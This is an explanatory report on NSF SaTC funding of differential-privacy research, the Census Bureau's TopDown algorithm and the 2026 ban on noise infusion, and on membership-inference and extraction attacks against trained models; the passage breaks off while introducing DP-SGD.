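# NSF SaTC funding of privacy-preserving machine learning and differential privacy

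## The SaTC programme and the idea of differential privacy

The Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) programme is the main channel through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays university researchers to study computer security and privacy. It grew out of an earlier NSF programme, Trustworthy Computing, and in December 2024 NSF rewrote its terms and renamed it Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0). Much of what it funds, such as work on secure chips, malware, network defence and cybersecurity teaching, has little to do with personal data. One strand of the research concerns how to publish statistics or train machine-learning models using records about people without exposing the people in them.

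Deleting names from records does not reliably protect the people in them. A few ordinary details, such as a birth date, a postcode or some film ratings, are often enough to identify someone, and researchers have repeatedly identified people in data that its owners had released as anonymous. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any output of a computation. Much of SaTC's privacy work either builds on it or measures what goes wrong without it.

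### How a proposal becomes an award

NSF posted the current solicitation, NSF 25-515, on 6 December 2024. The call is still open. Its listing on the federal grants site (NSF, 2024), last updated on 5 October 2026, gives 25 January 2027 as the next target date. The full solicitation, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, limits research projects to $1.2 million over up to four years. Education projects can normally receive $500,000, and "seedling" projects on special topics $300,000. NSF expects to make about 75 awards, 60 for research and 15 for education, and to spend $60 million a year if funds are available. Sixty research awards at the full $1.2 million would cost $72 million, so not every project can receive the maximum.

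Privacy appears in several of the topics on which NSF invites proposals. NSF lists privacy theory under "foundations", next to cryptography and statistics. It lists privacy-enhancing technologies, information leakage and the trustworthy generation of synthetic data under "information ecosystems". Privacy-preserving machine learning comes under "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence", together with attacks on AI systems. Every research proposal must describe the risk or threat it addresses, and NSF rejects projects that mainly develop offensive techniques. A study of what a trained model leaks therefore fits the programme best when it also contributes to defences.

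NSF accepts proposals at any time but encourages applicants to submit by the last Monday of September or January, since a late proposal may miss a panel meeting. An NSF programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts read each proposal. They apply NSF's two standard criteria, intellectual merit (whether the work could advance knowledge) and broader impacts (whether it could benefit society). For SaTC research, they also judge whether the scope justifies the budget. The programme officer weighs the experts' advice and recommends an award or a refusal to the division director. NSF tries to answer within six months. Even after a favourable answer, another office must review the finances, and only a grants officer can commit the money. Across all its programmes, NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in fiscal year 2025 and funded 8,377, or about 19%, according to the overview that accompanies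 its *FY 2027 Budget Request*. SaTC's own rate may differ.

The $1.2 million cap rules out projects as large as those funded by the old Frontier awards, SaTC's largest grants, which each gave a large team several million dollars. A Frontier team with the same plan today would have to split it into separate proposals, but nobody may take part in more than two SaTC research proposals in twelve months. NSF has also removed the Transition to Practice designation for projects that turned research results into something people could use. It now directs such projects to other programmes, including Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP), which a different NSF directorate runs. SaTC research budgets can still include up to $50,000 for turning results into teaching material.

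SaTC now funds small and mid-sized projects that are fairly fundamental. That is a defensible choice for NSF, but much of the difficulty with differential privacy has been in turning theorems into usable software, and SaTC no longer has a designated place for that work.

### What differential privacy promises

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that is the same except for the presence or absence of one person's record. Let M be a computation with some randomness in it, so that two runs on the same data can give different answers. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

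Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must hold with D and D′ in either order, so including one person's data can multiply or divide the probability of any output by at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss parameter. When ε is close to zero, e^ε is close to 1, and the person's data makes almost no difference to the probability of any output.

A count is the easiest case. Suppose 40 people in a survey have a certain illness, and a researcher wants to publish that number. One person joining or leaving can change the count by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough to make it ε-differentially private. This noise is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, whose probability density at x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|), so large values are exponentially rare. With all 40 people in the data, the density of publishing a figure y is proportional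 to e^(−ε|y−40|). With one of them gone, it is proportional to e^(−ε|y−39|). The distances from y to 40 and from y to 39 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. The last column below shows the most confident an observer can become about whether a particular person is in the data after seeing the published figure. This assumes the observer knows everyone else's record and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the person is included.

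| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Range holding 95% of published counts (true count 40) | Most that a 50% belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 to 70 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 37 to 43 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 39.7 to 40.3 | 99.995% |

At ε = 10 the guarantee still exists on paper, but it rules out very little.

The amount of noise depends on ε, not on the size of the count. A standard deviation of 14 is 35% of a count of 40 but only 0.035% of a count of 40,000, so national totals barely change, while figures for small towns and small minorities can become useless. Most disputes over differential privacy in official statistics start from this difference in accuracy.

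Other statistics need noise scaled to the most that one person could change the answer. For a total of incomes, that amount has no natural limit, since a single billionaire can change the total by billions. The analyst therefore caps every income at some maximum, accepts the error this causes, and scales the noise to that maximum. Differentially private training of machine-learning models uses the same method, but caps each training example's influence instead of each person's income.

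The ε values of repeated releases add up. If one release can shift the probability of its output by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and a second release with fresh noise by at most e^ε₂, then the pair can shift it by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). Ten counts at ε = 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of 1. An attacker who obtains a hundred noisy copies of the same count at ε = 0.1 can average them, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to 14/√100, or 1.4. The total ε has by then risen to 10. An organisation that takes the guarantee seriously has to set a limit on the total ε, count everything it publishes from the data towards that limit, and stop publishing from the data when it reaches that limit.

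Adding up the ε values of separate releases gives a safe but overly high bound on the total privacy loss. A common relaxation of the definition adds a tiny quantity δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The bound for many small releases then grows roughly with the square root of their number. With δ at one in a million, a hundred releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of about 6.3 instead of 10. This slower growth is a large part of what makes private training possible, because training a model uses the data thousands of times.

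Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of taking part in a study, but not from what the study finds out about the world. If a survey shows that nurses in one city earn more than people thought, an observer learns something about every nurse there, including those who never answered. The mathematics also doesn't determine ε, so somebody has to choose it by deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given amount of protection.

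### One award from start to finish

Harvard's project Privacy Tools for Sharing Research Data, NSF award CNS-1237235, was an early and large attempt to make this theory usable by non-theorists. The university announced the grant in *New tools will make sharing research data safer in cyberspace* (2012) as nearly $5 million from SaTC over four years, about four times what one SaTC research project can now receive. The project ran longer than announced. Harvard's *Privacy Tools for Data Sharing*, the page for the closing workshop, describes a five-year Frontier project ending in spring 2018.

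Salil Vadhan, a theoretical computer scientist, led the project. The other investigators were the political scientist Gary King, the data-privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney and the lawyer Phil Malone, and Dwork took part from Microsoft Research. Under the present rules, someone whose main job is at a company could not be senior staff on a SaTC project. *The Privacy Tools Project* (Vadhan, 2017), the slides of his closing review, lists several failed grant proposals and a small gift from Google before the successful application to NSF.

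The team started from a problem in social science. Harvard runs Dataverse, a repository that held 75,000 datasets by 2017, and depositors restrict access to some of them because the data describe real people. A researcher who wants a restricted dataset may spend months negotiating for access, often without knowing whether the data will be useful. The team set out to build tools that would let researchers share such data without training in privacy law, computer science or statistics.

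Vadhan describes three tools that work together. The first, DataTags, interviews a depositor to help set the rules for storing and using the dataset. The second, with the working name Robot Lawyers, turns those rules into a data-use agreement. The third, PSI (Private data Sharing Interface), uses differential privacy. The depositor sets a total privacy budget, ε, and chooses which statistics to release. PSI then divides the budget among them and adds the noise. The public can see the noisy statistics, but access to the raw data remains restricted. Outside researchers can explore these statistics to decide whether to apply for the full dataset.

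Several of the 61 publications from Harvard University's *Privacy Tools for Sharing Research Data* address questions that a tool like PSI raises and the definition of differential privacy leaves open. Jack Murtagh and Vadhan studied how to compute the smallest total ε that holds for a set of releases. They proved that the exact answer is intractable in general and gave a fast method for approximating it, which matters for PSI because any privacy budget saved allows less noise. Vishesh Karwa and Vadhan worked out differentially private confidence intervals for the mean of a normal population, which social scientists need to make use of a noisy average. Victor Balcer and Vadhan addressed the information that can leak when computers round numbers, since the privacy proof for Laplace noise assumes exact real numbers.

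The legal papers address whether a data release complies with the law, which matters more to a university lawyer than the value of ε. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* (2018), Nissim and a team of computer scientists and lawyers turned the privacy requirement of FERPA, the US law on student records, into a mathematical definition and proved that differential privacy meets it. The argument depends on how accurately the definition reflects the statute, which a court might read differently. Still, the proof gives a compliance office a firmer basis for judging a release than an engineer's assurance.

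Vadhan acknowledged what had not worked. The original plan, in what he called a caricature, was to solve the biggest open problem in the theory, have summer interns implement the solution, and regard private data sharing as solved. In practice, a method with excellent error guarantees for very large datasets could do badly on the datasets people actually had, and even the simplest methods caused difficulties when people tried to run them. Interns could not develop the software alone, and there was a "long path from research prototypes to production software". Algorithms also did not remove institutions' own reasons for not sharing sensitive data. However, about 120 students, postdocs and interns took part in the project, and it produced theory that people outside Harvard could use.

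In December 2017, with the award nearly over, production-quality tools were still "in planning". That work later became OpenDP, an open-source software project for differential privacy that King and Vadhan set up at Harvard. Over more than five years, nearly $5 million of SaTC money had paid for the research, the people and a prototype, but not for dependable software. Even before OpenDP, SaTC was not the only funder. Harvard University's *Privacy Tools Project* lists the Sloan Foundation, the US Census Bureau and Google alongside NSF as funders of the wider effort. The Census Bureau had its own interest in the work because it had by then decided to use differential privacy for the 2020 Census.

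### Which results count as SaTC's

Because the funding is so mixed, it is easy to credit SaTC with too much. An award's title is the first clue to whether SaTC funded it. Titles of older SaTC awards often begin with "TWC", a holdover from Trustworthy Computing, and later ones with "SaTC". Under the current rules, a research proposal's title must begin with "SaTC 2.0: RES:", or with "Collaborative Research: SaTC 2.0: RES:" when several universities apply together.

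The programme field in NSF's public award record shows whether SaTC funded a grant. The title is not always enough, because the titles of NSF's grants to early-career faculty begin with "CAREER" even when SaTC supplies the money. The prefix of an award number is not enough either. The CNS in CNS-1237235, for example, stands for the Division of Computer and Network Systems, which also funds work outside SaTC.

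Published papers list their grants by number in the acknowledgements. A SaTC number there shows that the programme paid for part of the work, but not how much, and many papers on privacy and machine learning list several grants and include authors employed by companies. A shared author is even weaker evidence. Vadhan is connected to both OpenDP and the Harvard award, but OpenDP would need its own award record or acknowledgement to count as a SaTC result.

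### The money, and the fight over it

NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on all of SaTC 2.0, which ranges from chip security to classroom materials. It splits the expected awards between research and education but not by subject, so any estimate of privacy's share would be a guess.

Whether the $60 million arrives depends on NSF's budget, on which the White House and Congress have been far apart for two years. The administration requested $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2026, less than half of what NSF had the year before. As of early January, the House committee's bill provided $7.0 billion and the Senate committee's $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Congress enacted $8.75 billion, close to the Senate figure and under 1% less than the $8.83 billion of 2025, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*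 (2026).

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | House appropriators | Senate appropriators | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | 20% cut | $8.8 billion (draft) | No full-year sum as of early December 2026 |

The 2027 request repeats the attempt. It would cut funding for NSF's computing directorate, where SaTC's lead programme director works, from $933 million in 2025 to $346 million. It would also close the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, another of the four that support SaTC. Congress rejected very similar proposals a year earlier. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that House appropriators backed a 20% cut to NSF, while their Senate counterparts proposed a modest rise. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft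 on 12 November, and its bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives NSF $8.8 billion.

In the meantime, the government runs on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. In May, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would substantially change how all federal agencies award grants, and critics argue that it would put politics ahead of merit (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The stopgap law bars the budget office from carrying out the rule while the law is in force. Unless Congress renews the bar, the review process for SaTC proposals could change even if the programme keeps its funding.

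## From SaTC grants to the 2020 Census, and the 2026 ban on added noise

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect 2020 Census results. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person's answers, but the Bureau must also supply the figures states use to draw voting districts, down to the census block. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) gives an average of 29 residents per block in 2010. University groups with NSF money had worked on the conflict between these two duties for years before the count. In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, barred it from adding noise to new statistics.

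### From the awards to the algorithm

Cornell University received the first relevant award in 2010, under SaTC's predecessor, Trustworthy Computing. *Practical Privacy*, the project's record in CPS-VO, an online archive of NSF-funded research, describes work on synthetic data, artificial records with the statistical patterns of real ones. Statisticians had developed this method, and the Cornell team set out to add formal guarantees from computer science. The team focused on household data and took its problems from the Census Bureau and similar agencies.

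CPS-VO's *Utility for Private Data Sharing in Social Science* describes a Penn State project that followed in 2012 and focused on making noisy data useful. Standard significance tests don't account for added noise, so a social scientist who runs one on noisy data can miss a real effect or report a false one. The team worked on algorithms for producing noisy data and statistical tools for analyzing it. Its target was a social-science dataset with geographic detail, which resembles a census, though the award record doesn't mention the Census Bureau.

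Duke, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Colgate began a joint project, Re[DP], in 2014. In CPS-VO's record of the Duke award, *Re[DP]*, the team observed that companies and agencies had hardly adopted differential privacy, and named technology transfer to the Census as a goal. Amherst's grant of $550,023 ran until July 2020, according to the grants database Grantome. In their summary, *Re[DP]*, the lead investigators, Hay, Machanavajjhala and Miklau, list that transfer among the project's effects, along with privacy "bootcamps" for the Bureau and other agencies, the open-source tools DPComp, Ektelo and HDMM, and the winning code from a NIST contest.

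Ashwin Machanavajjhala is the clearest personal link between these awards and the census. He co-wrote *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022), the 14-author paper that describes the Bureau's method. It lists his affiliations as Duke and Tumult Labs, a company he founded with the other two Re[DP] investigators. Another co-author, Daniel Kifer, worked at both Penn State and the Bureau, but the archived record of the Penn State award lists no investigators, so his post there is weak evidence of a link. The paper cites two results from the Harvard award, on adding up privacy losses and on the limits of computer arithmetic, but none of the three Re[DP] tools. It acknowledges no grants, so TopDown itself does not count as a SaTC result.

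The Bureau had already used differential privacy in 2008, in OnTheMap, a public map of where people live and work. Its *Protecting The Statistics* (2018) describes this as the first use by any organisation. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and John Abowd, later the lead author on TopDown, wrote the 2008 paper behind it with two others, so their collaboration is older than all of these awards.

Most of the work on TopDown, which began in 2016, took place inside the Bureau. Eight of the TopDown paper's 14 authors worked there when it appeared, two more had worked there earlier, and three came from a contractor, Knexus. The wider research also had funding from outside SaTC. The Ektelo and HDMM papers acknowledge funding from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, as well as NSF. NSF and the Bureau also ran a joint research network outside SaTC, and the Sloan Foundation helped fund the Harvard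 effort. The most the documents support is that SaTC probably helped keep a small group of specialists working on census-like problems until the Bureau needed them.

### How TopDown works

For the redistricting tables, TopDown starts from a confidential file with one record per person. Each record gives the person's block, one of eight types of residence, whether the person is an adult, whether the person is Hispanic, and one of 63 combinations of races. Excluding the block, these attributes have 8 × 2 × 2 × 63 = 2,016 possible combinations.

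The algorithm first counts people in the nation and in each state, county, tract, block group and block. At each of these six levels, it computes the total population, several breakdowns such as race by age group, and the full set of 2,016 counts. It then adds a random whole number, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, to each count.

Adding noise only to the blocks and summing them would be simpler, but the errors would accumulate. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of about 5.9 million blocks would give the national total a standard deviation of about 2,400. If the Bureau instead splits the same privacy budget equally among the six levels and measures the nation directly, the national total's standard deviation is about 2.4.

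The noisy counts can be negative, and they don't add up from one level to the next. The second phase repairs this from the top down:

1. For the nation, the algorithm finds the non-negative counts that best fit the noisy ones, giving more weight to the more precise measurements. It then rounds them to whole numbers and fixes them.
2. It does the same for the states, with the added condition that they sum to the national counts. Each state's total population must equal the true census figure, because the states' shares of seats in the House of Representatives depend on it.
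3. It repeats the process for the counties in each state, then for tracts, block groups and blocks.
4. It writes out an artificial record for every person, and the Bureau makes its tables from those records.

The Bureau also adds no noise to each block's count of housing units or to the number and type of its occupied group quarters, such as prisons and dormitories. It does add noise to the number of people living in them.

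The adjustment creates a bias that the noise alone does not have. At the final settings, the noise in each of a block's 2,016 detailed counts has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Nearly all of those counts are truly zero in a block of 29 people, and the noise pushes more than 40% of the zeros below zero. The algorithm has to raise the negative counts, so small counts tend to come out too high. The blocks must still sum to their block group, so the extra people have to come out of larger counts. The Bureau's test on 2010 data shows the result:

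| True population of block | Number of blocks | Average size of error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191,175 | 2.7 | +2 |
| 1 to 9 | 1,823,665 | 3.3 | +1 |
| 10 to 99 | 3,666,266 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 100 to 999 | 707,291 | 9.2 | −5 |
| 1,000 or more | 9,805 | 27.1 | −26 |

TopDown can only add people to an empty block, so the first row implies that it placed about 525,000 people in blocks where nobody lived. The Bureau could have avoided much of this by publishing the noisy counts, but its tabulation software required whole numbers, and a figure of −1.3 residents would have confused most users.

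### A large ε

In June 2021 the Bureau set the final ε for the redistricting data at 19.61, the sum of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, according to the Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*. This sum overstates the privacy loss. The Bureau measured privacy loss with a related quantity, ρ (rho), which suits this kind of noise. Adding the two ρ values first, for a total of 2.63, and then converting to ε gives about 18.2, with δ at one in ten billion.

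Even at an ε of 18.2, one person's data could in principle multiply the probability of an output by about 80 million. That is close to worthless as a guarantee about everything in a person's record. Some single facts have better protection, because the Bureau allocated only 4% of the budget for people to block-level counts. Suppose an observer knows everything about a woman except which block she lives in within her block group (as TopDown draws block groups). Her block then has an ε of about 3.2, by the same conversion and leaving aside the counts the Bureau published exactly.

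The Bureau chose these numbers by looking for the smallest budget that would make the data fit for redistricting, then raising it after other users asked for more accurate figures. Total ρ rose from 1.095 in the April 2021 trial release to 2.63 in the final one.

### Did the old tables expose people?

The Bureau based its case for the change on an attack on its own 2010 data. For that census, it had relied on swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households in nearby areas, and had published about 150 billion statistics. Each published count works as an equation about the people in a block, and with enough equations a computer can solve for the individual records.

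Bureau staff rebuilt a record for every person in the country from a small part of the published tables. Abowd and Hawes report that 91.8% of these records matched the confidential file on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, with ages over 21 in groups of two to five years. The match rate was 74.0% in blocks of one to nine people, where the Bureau had swapped most heavily.

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota had criticized the Bureau for having no control group in its earlier experiment, in which about 46% of records matched on exact age. A block of a thousand people contains someone of almost every common combination of age and sex, so a made-up person will often match a real one. They simulated this and concluded that chance would produce most of the reported matches.

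That was a fair criticism of the experiment's design, but chance does not explain the later figures for the smallest blocks. Even in a block of nine people, a guess at sex and age group based on national frequencies would match someone only about a fifth of the time, even without having to match race. An agreement rate of 74% suggests that the old tables revealed most people's answers nearly intact.

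A rebuilt record has no name on it, so to identify someone, an attacker must link it to an outside file that contains names. The harm depends on what the attacker learns that the file didn't already contain. Bureau staff correctly re-identified tens of millions of people, according to *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the algorithm's effect on redistricting. But they could check their matches against the confidential answers, which an outside attacker could not do.

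### Redistricting

Christopher Kenny and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case against TopDown in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*. Using the April 2021 trial data, they found that TopDown systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. They warned that districts drawn from such data would probably violate courts' current interpretation of the equal-population rule. They also found that the noise did not prevent accurate predictions of an individual's race.

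The Bureau's test at the final settings shows the same pattern. The population was on average 2.9 people too low in the most racially mixed fifth of block groups and 1.7 too high in the least mixed fifth. The pattern almost disappears at the tract level, where the typical error in total population is about two people. A district made up mostly of whole tracts will therefore have a nearly correct population. The counts are less reliable for districts whose boundaries cut through tracts and for the districts of very small town councils.

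*Census TopDown*, which uses reconstructed Texas records, is more reassuring than Kenny's study. It concludes that mapmakers could still balance district populations and courts could still detect racially polarised voting. Abowd and colleagues also tested 73 redistricting cases from the Justice Department and found that the largest group's share of the population stayed within five percentage points of the 2010 figure at least 95% of the time. Five points is a loose standard for a district where a minority makes up 51% of the residents, but they report that such districts changed by only a few people.

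The count was not exact before TopDown either. The Bureau compared the algorithm's error with two simulations of ordinary census error, one of the variation between repeated censuses and one of people missed or counted twice:

| Average size of error in total population | TopDown | Repeating the census | Missed and double-counted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 4.8 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| County | 1.75 | 117 | 964 |

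The added noise is trivial for counties, but for blocks it is about as large as the errors already in the data, and it comes on top of them. Swapping, the method used in 2010, altered race and other characteristics but left each block's total and adult populations unchanged, so in 2020 redistricting officials lost the unaltered block population counts they had in 2010.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data, and 16 other states backed the suit (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, 2026). A district court denied Alabama's request, and the Census Bureau released the data that August.

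### The ban on noise

The Commerce Department settled the argument differently on 4 June 2026, with Department Administrative Order (DAO) 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*. The order covers every statistical product from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). It prohibits noise infusion, which it defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values. The agencies must prefer coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or giving ranges. They may suppress figures only when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would make a product substantially less accurate or usable. The confidentiality laws still apply, so the agencies must withhold whatever they can't protect by these two methods.

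The ban covers more than differential privacy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised on 17 August, also counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the Bureau cannot return to swapping, the method it used from 1990 to 2010. The order does not affect data already published, including the 2020 Census, and the Bureau can still use internal files that already contain noise. Outside researchers in the Bureau's secure data centres may use other methods, and Bureau staff may too in papers that carry a disclaimer.

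The Department argues that accuracy comes first. The Bureau says that noise led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters also find coarsening more transparent and easier to understand. This argument has some merit, because anyone can see that a suppressed figure is missing, but few users would know that TopDown had put people in an empty block.

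But rounding a count also makes it wrong. Rounding to the nearest ten produces errors with a standard deviation of about 2.9, twice that of the noise needed to protect a single count at ε = 1. Rounding also gives no comparable privacy guarantee, since one extra person can move a count from 44 to 45 and the published figure from 40 to 50. The Association of Public Data Users makes the same point about accuracy in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026).

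The Bureau has tried suppression before. In 1970 it withheld tables that covered fewer than five households. It stopped using it for the 1990 Census because users disliked the gaps and because, Abowd and Hawes write, it had realised that suppression did not fully prevent re-identification.

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a guest post by a co-inventor of differential privacy with many co-signers, shows how coarsened figures can fail to protect privacy. In Dwork's example, a town has one brewery and one bottling company, so the Bureau publishes only their combined number of employees. But the brewery is publicly owned and reports its own staff numbers. If it reports 30 employees and the Bureau's total is 50 (both numbers are invented), anyone can work out that the bottling company employs 20. Grouping the data further would hide this but make the data less useful to anyone planning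 to open a brewery. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines makes the general point that banning noise does not remove the trade-off between privacy and usefulness.

Dwork also argues that the motive was political. She cites the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' status even if the census asked about citizenship. Dwork replies that the law already requires the Bureau to hide such answers. She also argues that the Department skipped legally required procedures, but this is less clear. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) notes that internal orders of this kind do not need the usual public comment period, though many data users thought the process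 inadequate for so large a change.

### What happens to the data

The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. It will gradually move the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, to the new methods and expects to finish by 2029. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and will not change. The Bureau is still looking for a way to protect County Business Patterns, its local figures on firms and jobs. Some employment data will keep their noise for now because the Bureau's agreements with the states require it.

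Data users describe a rougher transition. APDU says the one-year results of the American Community Survey are delayed indefinitely, and it expects rural areas to lose the most detail. In Kansas, for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) warns that local data may become less timely, detailed and useful. Bureau officials conceded in August that the ban will prevent them from publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

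Redistricting is the hardest case. According to Abowd and Hawes, block-level redistricting data were last published without noise in 1990. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families gives the date as 1980, when the tables had much less detail on race and no separate figures for adults. If the Bureau has to choose between block totals and detailed race data in 2030, officials who enforce the Voting Rights Act will have less data to use.

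Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned the evidence for the order and the way the Department adopted it. As of early December 2026, the order appears to stand unrevised, with no publicly known lawsuit or bill to overturn it. America First Legal, a conservative law group, has sued on the other side of the issue, challenging the use of differential privacy in the 2020 Census and seeking new data from that count. Judges ruled that the group had sued too late, and it refiled the case in February 2026, 404 Media reports.

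## Testing what a trained model reveals about its data

Census Bureau staff tested their old tables by trying to rebuild the records behind them. Researchers can test a machine-learning model in much the same way, because organisations also compute models from people's records and then let others use them. For example, the answers from a hospital's public prediction tool may show whose files the hospital used, even though it does not publish those files. SaTC has funded some of the work on measuring this leakage, as well as studies of how well differential privacy limits it.

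### Why training records stand out

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. The model learns patterns that hold for people in general, but also details peculiar to those examples. A model that learns too many of these details is overfitted, meaning it does better on its training data than on new data from the same population. It also tends to give more confident answers on its training records. Membership inference uses this difference to decide whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

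In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues built the first such test for machine-learning models. An outsider doesn't know how confident a model is on its own training records, so the team trained "shadow models" on similar data, using the same commercial service as the target. Because they knew which records each shadow model was trained on, they could label its answers "in" or "out". They then trained a classifier to tell the two apart and applied it to the target's answers.

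They tested each target on equal numbers of members (records in the training data) and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives some of their results for models from Google's service. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members.

| Training data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the test |
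|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Shopping records, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Shopping records, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Location check-ins, 30 classes | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

Models with almost no gap between training and test accuracy leaked almost nothing. But overfitting explains only part of the leakage, since the location model had nearly the same gap as the 100-class shopping model and leaked much less. Models that sort people into more classes have to retain more detail about them, and their outputs give an outsider more information.

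Hiding the model's confidence gave only partial protection. When a shopping model returned only its chosen label, the test's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. Regularisation, a standard way to discourage overfitting, reduced the test's accuracy to 77% at one setting and raised the model's accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%. A developer can therefore improve both privacy and accuracy up to a point. Stronger regularisation brought the test close to guessing but made the model less accurate.

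The paper's acknowledgement lists NSF grant 1409442 and a Google Research Award. It does not name the NSF programme behind the grant, so it does not show whether SaTC funded the work.

### Counting false accusations

Two membership tests can be equally accurate on a pool split evenly between members and non-members, yet pose different privacy risks. Suppose a loose test flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members, while a strict test flags 10% of members and no non-members. Both are right 55% of the time, but the strict test identifies a tenth of the members with certainty, while the loose test does little better than guessing. The loose test is even less reliable when most candidates are non-members. In a pool of 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members, it would flag 550 members and 44,550 non-members.

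*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), a paper supported by SaTC grant 1717950, examined pools with unequal numbers of members and non-members. It also reports that, on a set of shopping records, the Shokri test had a precision of about 67% and flagged members at a rate close to 50 percentage points higher than non-members. If half the records were members, these figures imply that the test flagged nearly every member and about half of the non-members.

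In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) proposed the measure that most researchers now use. It is the true-positive rate, the share of training-set members correctly identified, at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% of non-members wrongly flagged. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard. All six authors worked at Google, and one was also at the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

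The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) was ten times as powerful as older tests at low false-positive rates. Those tests applied one threshold to every record, but some records are easy for any model and others are hard even for a model trained on them. LiRA therefore compares many shadow models trained with a particular record to many trained without it. It fits a bell curve to each group's scores on that record and checks which curve better fits the target model's score. This takes a lot of computing, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the standard procedure often requires too many models to be practical. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art when enough shadow models are available. A newer method in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) raised the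 true-positive rate by over 25% compared with strong existing tests at low false-positive rates.

### Extraction and inversion

Membership inference tests whether a known record was in the training data, while training-data extraction recovers all or part of a record from the model's output. With a language model, a researcher typically supplies the beginning of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Bargav Jayaraman's experiments at the University of Virginia recovered email addresses, passwords and login details from large language models, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*.

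In model inversion, which many papers call attribute inference, an attacker who knows most of a person's record uses the model's answers to guess the rest, such as a diagnosis. It is harder to interpret as a privacy breach, because a good model captures real patterns in the population. Shokri and colleagues discuss an experiment that inferred patients' genetic markers from a model of drug dosage. The guesses were only 4% better for people in the training data than for people outside it. Most of what the attacker learned was therefore medical science, which differential privacy does not hide.

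### Training with a proven limit

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits what any of these attacks can learn from one example's presence. Martín Abadi and colleagues described it in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training takes a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, a list of numbers showing how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that example. It then moves the parameters according to the average and repeats this thousands of times. DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

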